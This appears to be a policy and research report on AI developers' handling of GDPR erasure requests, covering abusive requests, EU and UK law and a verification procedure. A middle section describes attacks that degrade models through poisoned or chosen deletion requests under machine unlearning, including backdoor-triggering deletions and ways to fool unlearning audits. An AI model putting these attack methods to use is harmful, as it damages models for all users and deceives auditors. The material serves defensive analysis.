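| He sent a fax with a full letterhead | Yes |
| He didn't complain to a data protection authority | Yes, the GDPR also lets people go straight to court |
| He didn't appear in court in person | Yes, if they had a lawyer |

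Taylor Wessing finds the court's overall reasoning convincing but questions the weight of some of these items, especially the missing complaint to a regulator. Without the public reports, the case would be weak. A developer that looked only for the other signs would suspect many ordinary customers.

### Does the ruling reach deletion requests?

*Brillen Rottler* was about access, so applying it to erasure is an inference, but the case for doing so is fairly strong. Article 12(5) uses the same words for both rights, and the Court based its test on a general principle that nobody may use EU law for abusive ends. The Court also said that wrongly refusing an erasure request can lead to compensation, so someone could try TC's scheme with deletion requests.

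Suppose a man opens an account with Claude, types in some personal details and, thirteen days later, demands their deletion. He hopes Anthropic will miss the deadline so that he can claim €1,000. If Anthropic could prove that motive, the Court's reasoning would almost certainly allow it to refuse. But refusing would make little sense, because deleting the account takes almost no effort and leaves him with little to sue over, whereas a refusal gives him the dispute he wanted and might be a mistake.

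The test fits other deletion requests badly. If the optician was right, TC didn't care about the copy he asked for. A dentist who really was suspended and wants ChatGPT to stop mentioning it does care about the deletion, and removing data is what the right to erasure is for. She also didn't artificially create the conditions for her request, since she never asked a crawler to collect articles about her. Her request may well fail, but calling it an abuse of rights would stretch the Court's test a long way.

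Asking whether someone volunteered their data also makes little sense when a developer took the text from the web. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, makes a similar point about life sciences companies, which often hold data that people provided because they needed treatment or the law required it.

Someone could manufacture a complaint by repeatedly asking ChatGPT leading questions until it accused them of a crime, then demanding deletion and damages. This comes closer to what TC allegedly did. The chat would be the best evidence of bad faith, but OpenAI should be slow to infer bad faith from it, because a person who has heard a rumour about a chatbot's answers may also ask leading questions to check whether it is true. If neutral questions also produce the accusation, the person has a real complaint, whatever their motive.

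### Four motives

A developer can refuse many unwelcome requests without claiming they are abusive, because Article 17(3) of the GDPR makes exceptions to the right to erasure. *Right to erasure*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, lists cases in which a company needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation, a public task, or archiving and research. The GDPR also has exceptions for public health and legal claims. For a chatbot's answers, the relevant exception will usually be freedom of expression and information.

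**Embarrassment.** Suppose Claire Martin appeared on a dating show at 19 and wants ChatGPT to stop telling her patients about it. She is embarrassed, as are many people who ask for erasure, and the law doesn't treat embarrassment as a bad motive. OpenAI only has to decide whether the public needs to know about her appearance, and it would be hard to argue that it does.

Suppose a doctor asks OpenAI to delete information about her recent suspension because it embarrasses her. OpenAI could refuse because patients have a use for that information. She might be just as embarrassed by information patients have no use for, and OpenAI would not have the same reason to refuse, so her embarrassment can't be what justifies the refusal.

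**Commercial advantage.** Suppose a clinician who is selling her practice wants OpenAI's chatbot to stop mentioning accurate reports that she overcharged patients. Patients and buyers have good reason to want those reports, so OpenAI can refuse without knowing about the sale. If the chatbot instead mentions a quarrel she had with a landlord fifteen years ago, her request may deserve to succeed, and her hope of getting a better price for the practice doesn't count against her.

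If someone offers to withdraw a deletion request in return for a payment, they can't care much about the deletion. OpenAI could then reasonably argue that the request is abusive, with the written offer as evidence.

**Hiding misconduct from voters.** Three weeks before an election, a deputy mayor in Lyon asks OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from mentioning his recent conviction for taking bribes. Whatever his reasons, OpenAI can refuse because voters need the information to judge him.

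A test of motive could do real harm here. If ChatGPT had invented the conviction, an innocent candidate would ask for its removal at the same time and for the same reason, to win votes. OpenAI should grant that request quickly. It needs to check whether the claim is true, since that is how the two candidates differ.

Timing could still give the guilty candidate an advantage. Under Article 18, someone who has objected can demand that a controller restrict its use of the data while it decides whether its own grounds are stronger. He might therefore keep the information out of ChatGPT's answers until after the vote, even if OpenAI then rejects his objection. Article 18 has exceptions, including one for important public interests, but it isn't clear that they cover a chatbot's answers. OpenAI can reduce this risk by deciding such requests within days, which is more likely if it doesn't also investigate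 the candidate's intentions.

A developer needs Article 12(5) to refuse requests meant to harass it, because none of the exceptions in Article 17(3) covers wasting a company's time.

Suppose a man who is angry with OpenAI sends it 300 removal requests in a week. After the Austrian case, OpenAI can't refuse them on the basis of their number alone. ChatGPT might have repeated a false claim about him in dozens of wordings, and he might have reported each one. If 290 of the requests concern answers that don't mention him, and he writes that he will keep going until the company shuts down, OpenAI has much better evidence of a bad motive. It should still deal with the ten that are about him, or at least explain why it won't.

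OpenAI would struggle to argue that 300 requests could overwhelm it, because it already handles so many deletion requests. Software can handle most of its existing requests, but a person has to judge what ChatGPT may say about someone. A small developer with two people reviewing such requests could make the argument more convincingly. The Court rejected complaints about workload because governments have a duty to fund regulators, and nobody has that duty towards a start-up.

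A fee may be a good way to deter this kind of abuse. It would make 300 requests expensive while still letting the man pursue the few that matter to him. But it would not stop the deputy mayor, who would willingly pay it.

Abuse is harder to prove when requests are part of an organised protest. If 5,000 people use a campaign group's template to ask a developer to delete their data, some will be hoping to inconvenience the developer. But Article 12(5) of the GDPR refers to requests "from a data subject", which suggests that the developer would have to prove abuse person by person.

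Most of the protesters would probably want their data deleted as well as wanting to make a point. The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), describes an abusive access request as one made for the "sole purpose" of claiming compensation. The judgment doesn't use the word "sole" in its answer, but it does contrast people who want to check on their data with people who want something else. Under that distinction, a protester who really wants the data deleted seems to have a legitimate motive.

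### The British approach

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, and its regulator, the ICO, refers to motive more openly. The ICO's *Your right to get your data deleted* gives the example of a request that clearly has "no real purpose" except to harass or disrupt an organisation. The organisation can refuse the request or charge a fee, but it must justify either decision.

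The ICO's *Manifestly unfounded and excessive requests*, part of its guidance for law enforcement bodies, says a request may be manifestly unfounded if the person clearly doesn't intend to exercise their right, or if the request is malicious. The organisation needs evidence, and "manifestly" means the problem must be obvious.

The University of Edinburgh's *Manifestly unfounded or excessive requests* gives staff the example of someone who offers to drop an access request in return for a benefit. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the ICO's signs of malice also include stating an intention to disrupt, making unsubstantiated allegations against particular people, and targeting an employee over a grudge.

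Unsubstantiated allegations are weak evidence of a bad motive in requests to AI developers. Someone who has just learned that a chatbot calls him a murderer may well accuse the company's staff of things he can't prove. A stated intention to disrupt is much stronger evidence, but few people put one in writing.

For the four motives above, British and EU law would probably lead to similar results. The embarrassed dentist, the dentist selling her practice and the deputy mayor all intend to exercise their right, so their requests aren't manifestly unfounded. Whether those requests succeed depends on the public-interest exceptions. Only the man with 300 requests risks a finding of malice.

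The two systems differ more on a person's history. In an earlier version of the same guidance, the ICO tells organisations not to presume a request is unfounded just because the person has made abusive requests before. The CJEU lets companies use such a pattern as evidence if something else supports it. A company could follow both rules by treating a bad record as a reason to look closely at a request but never as enough to refuse it. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, points out that *Brillen Rottler* is only persuasive in English courts. A developer therefore can't assume that a British judge would follow it.

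### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would make access requests easier to refuse. A company could refuse a request, or charge for it, when the person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". According to Mondaq, a recital in the proposal would require the company to establish the abuse only to a "reasonable level", which is a much lower standard than "unequivocally".

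The change was not yet law in early December 2026. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores them on privacy.

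Law firms that advise businesses describe the problem the Commission wants to solve. Freshfields' *When does a GDPR violation trigger compensation?* (2026) says that people have increasingly "weaponized" the right of access to manufacture breaches and extract money. In an earlier article, Freshfields complained that the same people sometimes send repeated requests, often to prepare for litigation, and that companies find these hard to reject. An earlier draft from the Council of the EU (2026) says the GDPR amendments would clarify and simplify the rules while preserving the existing level of protection.

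Preparing for litigation is often a good reason to want one's data. The German dental patient was doing this, as were Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), a netzpolitik.org article, gives the drivers as an example and reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. An employer might call a driver's request abusive because the driver wants better pay and has no particular interest in data protection.

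The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, took a middle position. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their opinion, they welcome a clearer definition of abuse but want it tied to abusive intention. That would keep the law close to *Brillen Rottler*. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, acknowledged in March that a first Council compromise had dropped several of the most dangerous changes, but still called for the whole package to be rejected.

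Tying abuse to intention seems right. Companies can already refuse manufactured claims, so a rule about "other purposes" would mostly let them refuse people like the dental patient. Supporters of such a rule fairly reply that the existing protection is slow and expensive. Brillen Rottler needed more than three years and a case before the EU's highest court to defeat a claim for €1,000, and many small companies would have paid. But that is a better argument for dismissing weak compensation claims quickly than for refusing more requests.

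The new ground would have only an indirect effect on deletion, because it applies to access requests. People often need access before they can ask for erasure, since they can't easily demand the removal of data they don't know about. If a developer refused Claire Martin a copy of her data because she was planning to sue, she might never learn what to ask it to delete. It is less clear whether the lower standard of proof would also apply to deletion requests.

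noyb's main objection to the governments' position lies elsewhere. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans that creates "massive loopholes for AI". For someone who wants to be left out of training data, this may matter more than any rule about motive. Many requests depend on showing that the developer's use of the data is unlawful or that the person's interests outweigh the developer's. If the law gives developers more freedom to train on personal data, they can refuse more of those requests on the merits and will have little need to accuse anyone of abuse.

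## Deletion requests designed to damage a model

If an AI developer used machine unlearning to carry out deletion requests, someone who wanted to harm the developer could design a request that damages the model for everyone who uses it. Researchers have shown this in experiments, first with image classifiers and later with language models. There is no known case outside the laboratory, and developers don't seem to use unlearning for requests from the public yet.

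### What unlearning assumes

An unlearning algorithm takes in a trained model and a forget set, which contains the examples to remove. Some algorithms also use the rest of the training data, called the retain set. The algorithm produces a new model that should behave as if the developer had trained it without the forget set. Most methods adjust the existing weights to save the compute that retraining would take.

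These methods assume that everything the developer removes (the forget set) was in the training set. An algorithm that only adjusts weights cannot detect when this assumption is false.

Suppose a simple model estimates the price of a dental crown by averaging five prices: €400, €500, €500, €500 and €600. It stores only their total, €2,500, and the number of prices. To unlearn the €600 price, the model's owner subtracts 600 from the total and divides by four, which gives €475. Retraining on the other four prices would give the same answer.

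Suppose someone asks the owner to remove a price of €2,100 that was never in the data. Subtracting it leaves a total of €400 and an estimate of €100, far below any real price. Retraining would have been safe, because the owner would have looked for €2,100 in the data and found nothing to remove.

A price of €2,100 is easy to notice, but small changes to the thousands of numbers that make up a photograph are hard to see. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such changes can be enough to ruin a simple classifier. Each altered example pushes the classifier slightly in the same wrong direction, until it misclassifies everything it was supposed to retain. The number of altered examples needed grows only with the square root of the training set's size, so a training set 100 times larger needs about ten times as many. The proof covers only linear models, so it doesn't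 explain what happens in a neural network.

### Requests that ruined image classifiers

*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that malicious users with permission to delete their own data could alter it first and make a model forget more than it should. Huang and colleagues focused on the subset assumption and whether a developer could check it.

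The experiments used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and on the larger ImageNet. The main unlearning method was gradient ascent. Training adjusts a model's weights to make the right label for each picture more probable, and gradient ascent does the opposite for pictures in the forget set. Honest forget sets of 10 to 100 images did little harm, and the CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled about 87 or 88 percent of test images correctly.

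The researchers then made barely visible changes to the images before submitting them. Test accuracy fell as low as 0.4 percent on ImageNet and 3.6 percent on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would get 10 percent right.

Those are the worst results from many attempts. With ten images, the drop in ImageNet test accuracy varied a lot and averaged 35 percentage points, compared with 88 points for 100 images. The attackers in these tests also had full access to the model's weights, which no outsider has for a model like ChatGPT's.

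It is less clear how well the attack works without that access. According to the paper's summary, accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to 8.5 percent, but the largest drop in its detailed results is 38 points, which would leave accuracy near 50 percent. Even this weaker attacker had to measure the model's performance after each of many trial deletions, and a developer is unlikely to allow a stranger that many.

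A more realistic attacker would prepare the request on a similar model of their own. When Huang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, requests with ten images reduced the target model's accuracy on the retain set by 48 points on average, while requests with 100 images reduced it by less than four.

An attacker can also concentrate the damage on one category. In another test, the researchers sharply reduced accuracy on a chosen category while accuracy on the others fell by less than 10 points. A developer might take much longer to notice this kind of damage than a complete failure of the model.

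### Can a developer check the data?

The obvious defence is to compare each submitted image with the training data. Huang and colleagues tested six ways of doing this on a forget set of 100 CIFAR-10 images.

Five of the six checks suit a developer that can't keep every image. Four of these use image hashes, short codes that summarise a picture's general appearance. The fifth uses an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network, to judge how similar two pictures look. The sixth requires the original images and compares them pixel by pixel. All six reject a submitted picture if it differs too much from what the developer has stored.

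None of them can require a perfect match, because an honest person's copy may have changed since the developer collected it. For instance, a phone or website may have compressed it. The researchers simulated this by saving the original images as JPEG files of varying quality.

Each check's score was the probability that it would rate a random malicious picture as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Most checks scored above 0.7 against crude alterations, but scores often fell well below 0.5 against subtle ones, because the malicious pictures were closer to the originals than the honest copies were. The embedding was highly effective against crude alterations but was the worst check against subtle ones.

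A stricter limit wouldn't separate honest requests from malicious ones. Suppose an honest person's compressed photo differs from the original by five units and a malicious one differs by three. Any limit that accepts the honest photo also accepts the malicious one, and a limit of two rejects both. Requiring an exact match would stop every altered image, but it would also turn away anyone whose only copy had been compressed.

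Huang and colleagues proposed a better method. The developer uses the submitted image only to search its records, then unlearns the closest stored original. Altered data never reaches the model, and an honest person with a compressed copy can still get the right image removed.

This only works if the developer keeps its training data, even though people are asking it to hold less. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Cooper et al., 2026) points out that the risks of storing data, such as breaches, increase over time. This is a serious drawback for a company that would otherwise delete its training data, but less so for one that keeps the data to train its next model.

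### Genuine data can also do harm

Using stored originals guarantees that the forget set is a subset of the training set, but an attacker can still choose which originals to remove. Huang and colleagues tested this by measuring the effect of unlearning each of 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 images. The classifier got 3.8 percent of the retain set wrong after unlearning a normal set and 30.9 percent wrong after unlearning the worst one.

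This attack is harder to carry out than the figure suggests, because the attacker would have to be entitled to delete all ten images and know that deleting those ten would damage the model. Deleting larger sets with gradient ascent also did less damage. When the researchers retrained the classifier from scratch, their choice of images to delete made little difference.

An attacker who plans ahead can do more damage. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes someone who first contributes training data containing a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes the model misbehave. The same person later asks the developer to delete ordinary, unaltered examples whose removal makes the trigger more effective. The researchers believe that no defence can fully prevent an attack that uses only genuine data in the deletion request. The requester could show a valid passport, prove that they supplied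 the data and send an exact copy of it, and still carry out the attack.

The number of requests would not necessarily reveal an attacker either. *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), a survey of such attacks, describes one version that submits all the requests at once and another that spreads them over time to avoid detection.

### Proof of ownership

A different danger is that one user might delete another's data. Some designs for unlearning systems deal with this by requiring proof of ownership. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, assume that a system would work roughly like this:

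1. When a user contributes an example, the developer attaches a unique identifier to it.
2. To request deletion, the user proves who they are, for instance with a digital signature that only they can produce.
3. The developer removes the record with that user's identifier and updates the model.
4. The developer gives the user a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed procedure and that the record is no longer in the training set.

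The identifier distinguishes identical contributions from different people. If two patients upload identical photographs of a dental leaflet, one can delete her copy without deleting the other's. A developer could also accept only the identifier in deletion requests, which would prevent users from sending altered data.

Ownership checks suit people who gave their data to the developer themselves, but not Claire Martin, the dentist in Lyon, who didn't contribute the web pages that mention her. If the developer treated each page's publisher as its owner, a newspaper could have its article about her removed from the model, but she couldn't, even though she is the data subject. A developer that required proof of ownership to establish standing would turn away almost everyone in her position.

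The cryptographic proof in the last step protects users from a dishonest developer, while the signature protects them from one another. *Machine Unlearning* (2023), a survey, lists proof of data ownership and proof of unlearning as separate requirements for a working right to be forgotten. Eisenhofer and colleagues built and tested only the part that checks the developer, using fairly small models, and left user authentication to existing tools.

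Most research on "verification" in this field is about dishonest developers. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of the subject, assumes that a company may claim to have unlearned data and then manipulate its records to pass an audit. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a company could pass this way even when the auditor repeated every step of its retraining. The company could choose other training examples that affected the model in much the same way as the deleted ones.

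Tests that use only a model's answers are also easy to fool. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, fooled such tests about 97 percent of the time without removing the data from the model. Their alternative, which requires the auditor to have access to the model's internals, compares the model's internal activity before and after unlearning. It caught more than 99 percent of these deceptions. The dentist could learn from these tests whether OpenAI had kept a promise to her, but they wouldn't help OpenAI decide whether to trust her request.

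### Attacks on language models

Huang and colleagues tested only image classifiers and unlearning methods based on gradient ascent, and left language models to later research. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, found a similar weakness in two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The weakness arises because unlearning often teaches the model to treat words from the forget set as a cue to give a wrong answer or say that it doesn't know, rather than erasing the information. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned a book called "Watermelon on the Moon". If a prompt asks about the book and also asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may fail to answer either question.

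A malicious request can turn everyday words into cues of this kind. Ren and colleagues trained the models on facts about invented authors, then had them unlearn 10 percent of those facts using a subtly altered forget set. The table shows how much of the correct answer the models gave to ordinary questions containing the affected words, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Repaired" refers to a defence the researchers designed.

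| Model and unlearning method | Honest request | Malicious request | Malicious request, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent with extra training on retained data | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Llama, a gentler form of gradient ascent | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Llama, training to say "I don't know" | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, gradient ascent with extra training on retained data | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
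| Mistral, a gentler form of gradient ascent | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Mistral, training to say "I don't know" | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The models answered questions without the affected words about as well as they did after an honest request. A developer that ran its usual tests might therefore miss the damage and release the model.

Screening the request didn't work well. When the researchers discarded the examples that looked most unusual to the model, average scores were still only 0.34 for Llama and 0.18 for Mistral. Further training on clean data helped Llama more, but it also brought back some of what both models were supposed to have forgotten.

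The repair in the table changes the unlearning method instead of screening requests. It trains the model to answer an ordinary question correctly even when material from the forget set appears beside it. This worked very well for Llama but only partly for Mistral. In one of the Llama tests, the model also reproduced noticeably more of the forgotten material than it did without the repair. Still, this kind of defence has an advantage over stricter screening because it doesn't reject anyone's request.

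Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked models that write out their reasoning before they answer in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*. After a malicious deletion request, the models gave wrong answers to chosen questions and supported them with plausible reasoning. Requesting the deletion of carefully selected genuine data could cause this, but altered data did more harm. When the request covered 5 percent of the training data, deliberate alterations succeeded three times as often as random ones. The study used only 20 target questions at a time, so its exact success rates are uncertain.

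Both studies had the models forget a large share of a small dataset. One person could hardly own 5 or 10 percent of the text used to train a commercial chatbot, and neither study shows what forgetting a few pages could do to a model of that size. Huang and colleagues needed only 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 0.2 percent, but their models were image classifiers.

Honest requests can cause a milder version of the same damage. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes how words from a forget set can unintentionally worsen answers to harmless questions. If OpenAI unlearned a false story about a dentist in Lyon, ChatGPT might become less reliable about other dentists there. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) proposes adding random noise during unlearning to make the model less sensitive to such words. According to the survey,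 this helps considerably without weakening the unlearning.

### Does any developer use unlearning for public requests?

In 2024, Huang and colleagues considered the risk of a real attack low because companies had not yet widely deployed unlearning. Deployment still seems limited in December 2026, and no major AI developer is publicly known to run unlearning on requests from the public. Some AI music companies say they can remove songs from a model after training, but Houghton (2026) questions this in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*

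Developers have good reasons to hold back from unlearning. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, calls the loss of model quality the most critical obstacle to deployment. The losses also accumulate. If each request made a model 3 percent worse, 20 requests would leave it with about 54 percent of its original quality (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). The 3 percent is illustrative, but *SoK* reports that real losses are often greater. OpenAI handles hundreds of thousands of deletion requests a year, so it couldn't run unlearning separately for each one even if every requester were honest.

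There is also new evidence that unlearned information remains recoverable. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models that had passed standard tests still revealed supposedly forgotten facts when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered these facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

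The remedies developers use now aren't vulnerable to these attacks. An output filter doesn't change the model's weights, and a developer that leaves data out of its next training run can leave out only data it already has.

If developers do adopt unlearning, they can avoid much of the danger by not accepting training examples from requesters. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes a system in which the user names only the person or subject to forget, and the developer builds the forget set. This would require less of the dentist than an ownership check. She would identify herself and the false claim, much as she does on OpenAI's current form, and could not submit altered data. OpenAI would still have to make sure that the data it unlearned was about her and not another Claire Martin.

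## Ordering the checks and correcting mistakes

Every check turns away some honest requesters, and each added check turns away more. If a developer runs three checks and each wrongly fails 5 percent of honest requesters, together they will turn away about 14 percent, assuming the failures are unrelated. A developer should therefore demand more proof only where wrongly granting a request would do more harm, and begin with the checks that burden the requester least.

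### A procedure

1. Work out what the person wants removed, and whether it is in an account, the training data or the model's answers.
2. Ask who would suffer if the request came from an impostor or rested on a false claim, and whether the developer could undo the removal.
3. If the information could do serious harm in the meantime and the removal is easy to undo, suppress it while deciding.
4. Check that the data is about the person named in the request.
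5. Decide whether the request would succeed if that person had really sent it. If it wouldn't, refuse it and explain why.
6. Check the requester's identity, and any agent's authority, as strictly as the answer to step 2 requires.
7. Carry out the removal and keep enough of a record to reverse it.

The identity check comes late because the requester's identity often doesn't affect the decision. A developer should refuse a request to hide a minister's recent conviction no matter who sent it, and an impostor does little harm by persuading OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from falsely saying that someone was suspended. OpenAI's form asks for proof of identity at the start, which avoids a second email that some people would overlook. But OpenAI could ask for the chat link and the reasons first, and request proof of identity only when its decision depends on it.

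Checking for abuse is not a separate step. The developer has to prove that a request is abusive, so it should raise the issue only when it already has strong evidence.

The developer also has to help find the data. Edvardsen's *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case* describes a man who asked Google to delist results without entering each web address in its form. A Stockholm court held that Google couldn't ignore the other information he had given, because a company can't restrict people's rights through the design of a form.

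The table suggests how much proof to ask for.

| What the developer would do | Harm if it is a mistake | Can the developer undo it? | Proof to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a page out of future training | Usually slight | Yes, at a later training run | The page's address |
| Stop giving out a home address | Usually slight | Yes | The answer and a working email address |
| Stop repeating a report about someone's work | The public may lose something it needs to know | Yes, if anyone notices | Evidence that the report is wrong or out of date |
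| Block a name | The person vanishes from the chatbot's answers | Yes, if anyone notices | A reply through contact details the developer found itself |
| Delete an account | The user may lose things they can't replace | Only for a short time | A fresh login |
| Unlearn data | The model may get worse for everyone | Only with a saved copy of the model | A match with the developer's own training data |

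### Four requests

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks OpenAI to delete all her chats. OpenAI should make her log in again and warn her about what she will lose. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a report on how organisations handle erasure requests, lists such a warning as good practice. OpenAI should also write to the email address on file and wait a week or so before making the deletion permanent. If the request actually came from an ex-partner who has her password, the email and the delay give her a chance to cancel it, unless he also controls her inbox.

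During that week, the developer should not use the chats. The EDPB describes an organisation that moves expired data to a separate system its employees can't reach and erases it a month later. A developer could hold deleted chats in a similar way, provided it then erases them. Some organisations in the EDPB's report thought they had complied with an erasure request when they had only let the user close an account, while the data stayed in their internal systems.

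A man who has never used Claude might find that it gives his home address to anyone who asks. Anthropic should suppress the address within hours and shouldn't ask for an identity document, which might show the same address. A delay could let a stalker find him, whereas hiding the address at an impostor's request would probably benefit the man.

The exception is someone who works from home. A rival could use this kind of request to hide a physiotherapist's practice, so if the practice itself advertises the address, Anthropic should ask for a reply from the practice's own phone number or email.

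Reviewers need to use more judgement when a regional councillor asks Google to stop Gemini from repeating a newspaper's report that he steered a contract to his brother. They should first compare Gemini's answer with the article. If the answer includes a court conviction but the article mentions only an investigation by prosecutors, Google should correct the answer that day, whoever complained.

If Gemini has accurately summarised a newspaper article, a councillor who asks Google to remove a claim about him needs evidence that the newspaper got it wrong. Without that evidence, the request will usually fail because of his public role, and Google can tell him so without checking his identity. If an election is near, suppressing the report while Google decides would give him most of what he wants. Gemini could instead attribute the claim to the newspaper and, if he has denied it publicly, add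 that he denies it. Mentioning a denial he has made only to Google would reveal his request.

Finally, suppose a reputation firm uploads a file of 5,000 passages about 400 people and asks a developer to unlearn them. The developer shouldn't feed the file to an unlearning algorithm, because someone may have altered the text to damage the model. Instead, it can search its own corpus for the passages, leave the matching pages out of its next training run and filter any harmful answers. This gives the firm's clients most of what they could reasonably want.

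When the request is to leave pages out of training, the developer could check the firm's authority by contacting a random sample of its clients. If 10 percent of the 400 permissions are forged, a sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one forgery. If only 1 percent are forged, the chance falls to about 27 percent. Sampling is good enough when a mistake does little harm, but not for deleting 400 accounts.

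A developer that uses unlearning should run it on a copy of the model, in small batches. It should then test the copy with ordinary questions that contain words from the forgotten passages, since the usual tests can miss damage that shows up on such questions. The developer should limit the size of each run rather than the number of requests a firm may send, because it can't refuse requests on their number alone.

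### How many of the people refused are honest?

The figures in this part are invented, because no AI developer has published how many of its requests are fraudulent. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 requests, of which 2 percent are fraudulent. Its check stops 80 percent of the fraudulent requests and 5 percent of the honest ones.

The check stops 160 of the 200 fraudulent requests. It also stops 490 of the 9,800 honest ones, so about three in four of the 650 people refused are honest.

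A developer could have a trained person review everyone who failed and let them send more evidence. Suppose the reviewer clears 90 percent of the honest people and 10 percent of the frauds. The review would then approve 441 more honest requests and 16 more fraudulent ones. Of the 193 people still refused, about a quarter would be honest.

Whether the reviews are worth their cost depends on how much harm wrongful refusals and frauds do. If each review takes €10 of staff time and each wrongful refusal does €50 of harm, the reviews prevent €22,050 of harm (441 × €50) and cost €6,500 (650 × €10). That leaves €15,550 to set against the 16 extra frauds, so the reviews are worthwhile unless the average fraud does more than about €970 of harm.

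The result changes a lot with the fraud rate:

| Share of requests that are frauds | Frauds stopped by the first check | Honest people stopped | Honest share of those stopped | Review pays if the average fraud does less harm than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 498 | 93% | €4,250 |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 75% | €970 |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 54% | €320 |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 36% | €100 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 20% | Never pays |

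The first check stops more honest people than frauds until the fraud rate reaches about 6 percent. At 20 percent, the reviewer spends so much time on frauds that the review costs more than the harm it prevents. Volokh's research suggests that a rate that high is plausible for court orders, where a better first check, such as looking up the order in the court's records, would help more than a second review.

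A reviewer could instead check the 9,350 requests that passed. With the same accuracy, this would catch 36 of the 40 remaining frauds but refuse 931 more honest people and cost €93,500 in staff time. It would be worthwhile only if the average fraud did more than about €3,900 of harm. That might be true of requests to wipe an account without a login, but it is unlikely to be true of requests to hide a home address.

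These calculations favor the review because they assume that everyone who fails comes back with more evidence. If half of the honest people who fail give up, the reviewer can correct only about 220 of the mistaken rejections.

They are also based on a large company. A start-up with ten requests a year and the same rates would face one fraud every five years, but its check would turn away an honest person about every two years, so it would do better to have someone read each request.

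### What regulators found in 2025

In 2025, 32 European supervisory authorities examined how controllers handle erasure requests. About 70 percent of the 764 controllers that responded had received fewer than ten requests a year, and most had received none in the previous two years, according to results the EDPB announced on February 18, 2026.

Controllers either rarely refused a request or refused more than half. The authorities that carried out enforcement actions found the refusals justified overall, and the EDPB suggests that controllers with high refusal rates can often rely on one of the law's exceptions. This is plausible, since a hospital that must keep its patients' records will refuse most requests to erase them. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of bad screening unless the reasons for the refusals are also reported.

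More than a dozen authorities reported problems with how controllers applied the exceptions. Some controllers treated an exception as automatic and didn't look at the individual case. Some online newspapers and similar outlets cited freedom of expression without any record of having weighed it against the person's privacy. Other controllers couldn't say how many requests they had refused.

The true situation may be worse, because the authorities contacted 7,943 controllers and fewer than one in ten replied. Most of the non-replies came from four countries where the response rate was between 0.6 and 14 percent. The EDPB lists possible reasons, including fear of investigation and having no procedure for handling requests. Controllers with compliance problems were presumably less likely to reply. More than half of the respondents were public bodies, so the results provide little evidence about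 AI companies in particular.

Seven authorities noticed that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians made a disproportionate share of the requests. If a developer adds a difficult check, the people who face it may therefore be less able than average to pass it.

### Before and after the decision

When a controller needs time to assess a request, the EDPB suggests restricting the use of the data until it decides. For a chatbot, this would mean an interim filter, which should cover one claim and expire on a set date so that a slow review doesn't become a permanent removal that nobody decided on. A developer can offer this readily to private individuals, but for someone like the councillor a quick decision is safer.

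The legal deadline of one month is a poor guide to how quickly a developer should act. A request about a home address needs attention within hours, and one about a claim concerning an election candidate within days. A request to leave a page out of training can wait, as long as the developer acts on it before the next run. If a request will take longer than a month, the developer has to tell the person, which some controllers in the 2025 exercise failed to do. Some also gave no reasons for their refusals or didn't mention that the person could complain to a supervisory authority.

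A refusal should tell an honest person what to do next. Instead of "We were unable to verify your request", the developer could write "We can't tell whether this answer is about you or another dentist called Claire Martin, but a link to your practice's website would help", which lets her fix the problem in a minute. When a check relies on secrets, such as the date of the first payment, the developer should name the kinds of evidence it will accept but not say which detail was wrong. An impostor who learns that he got the date wrong can try another one.

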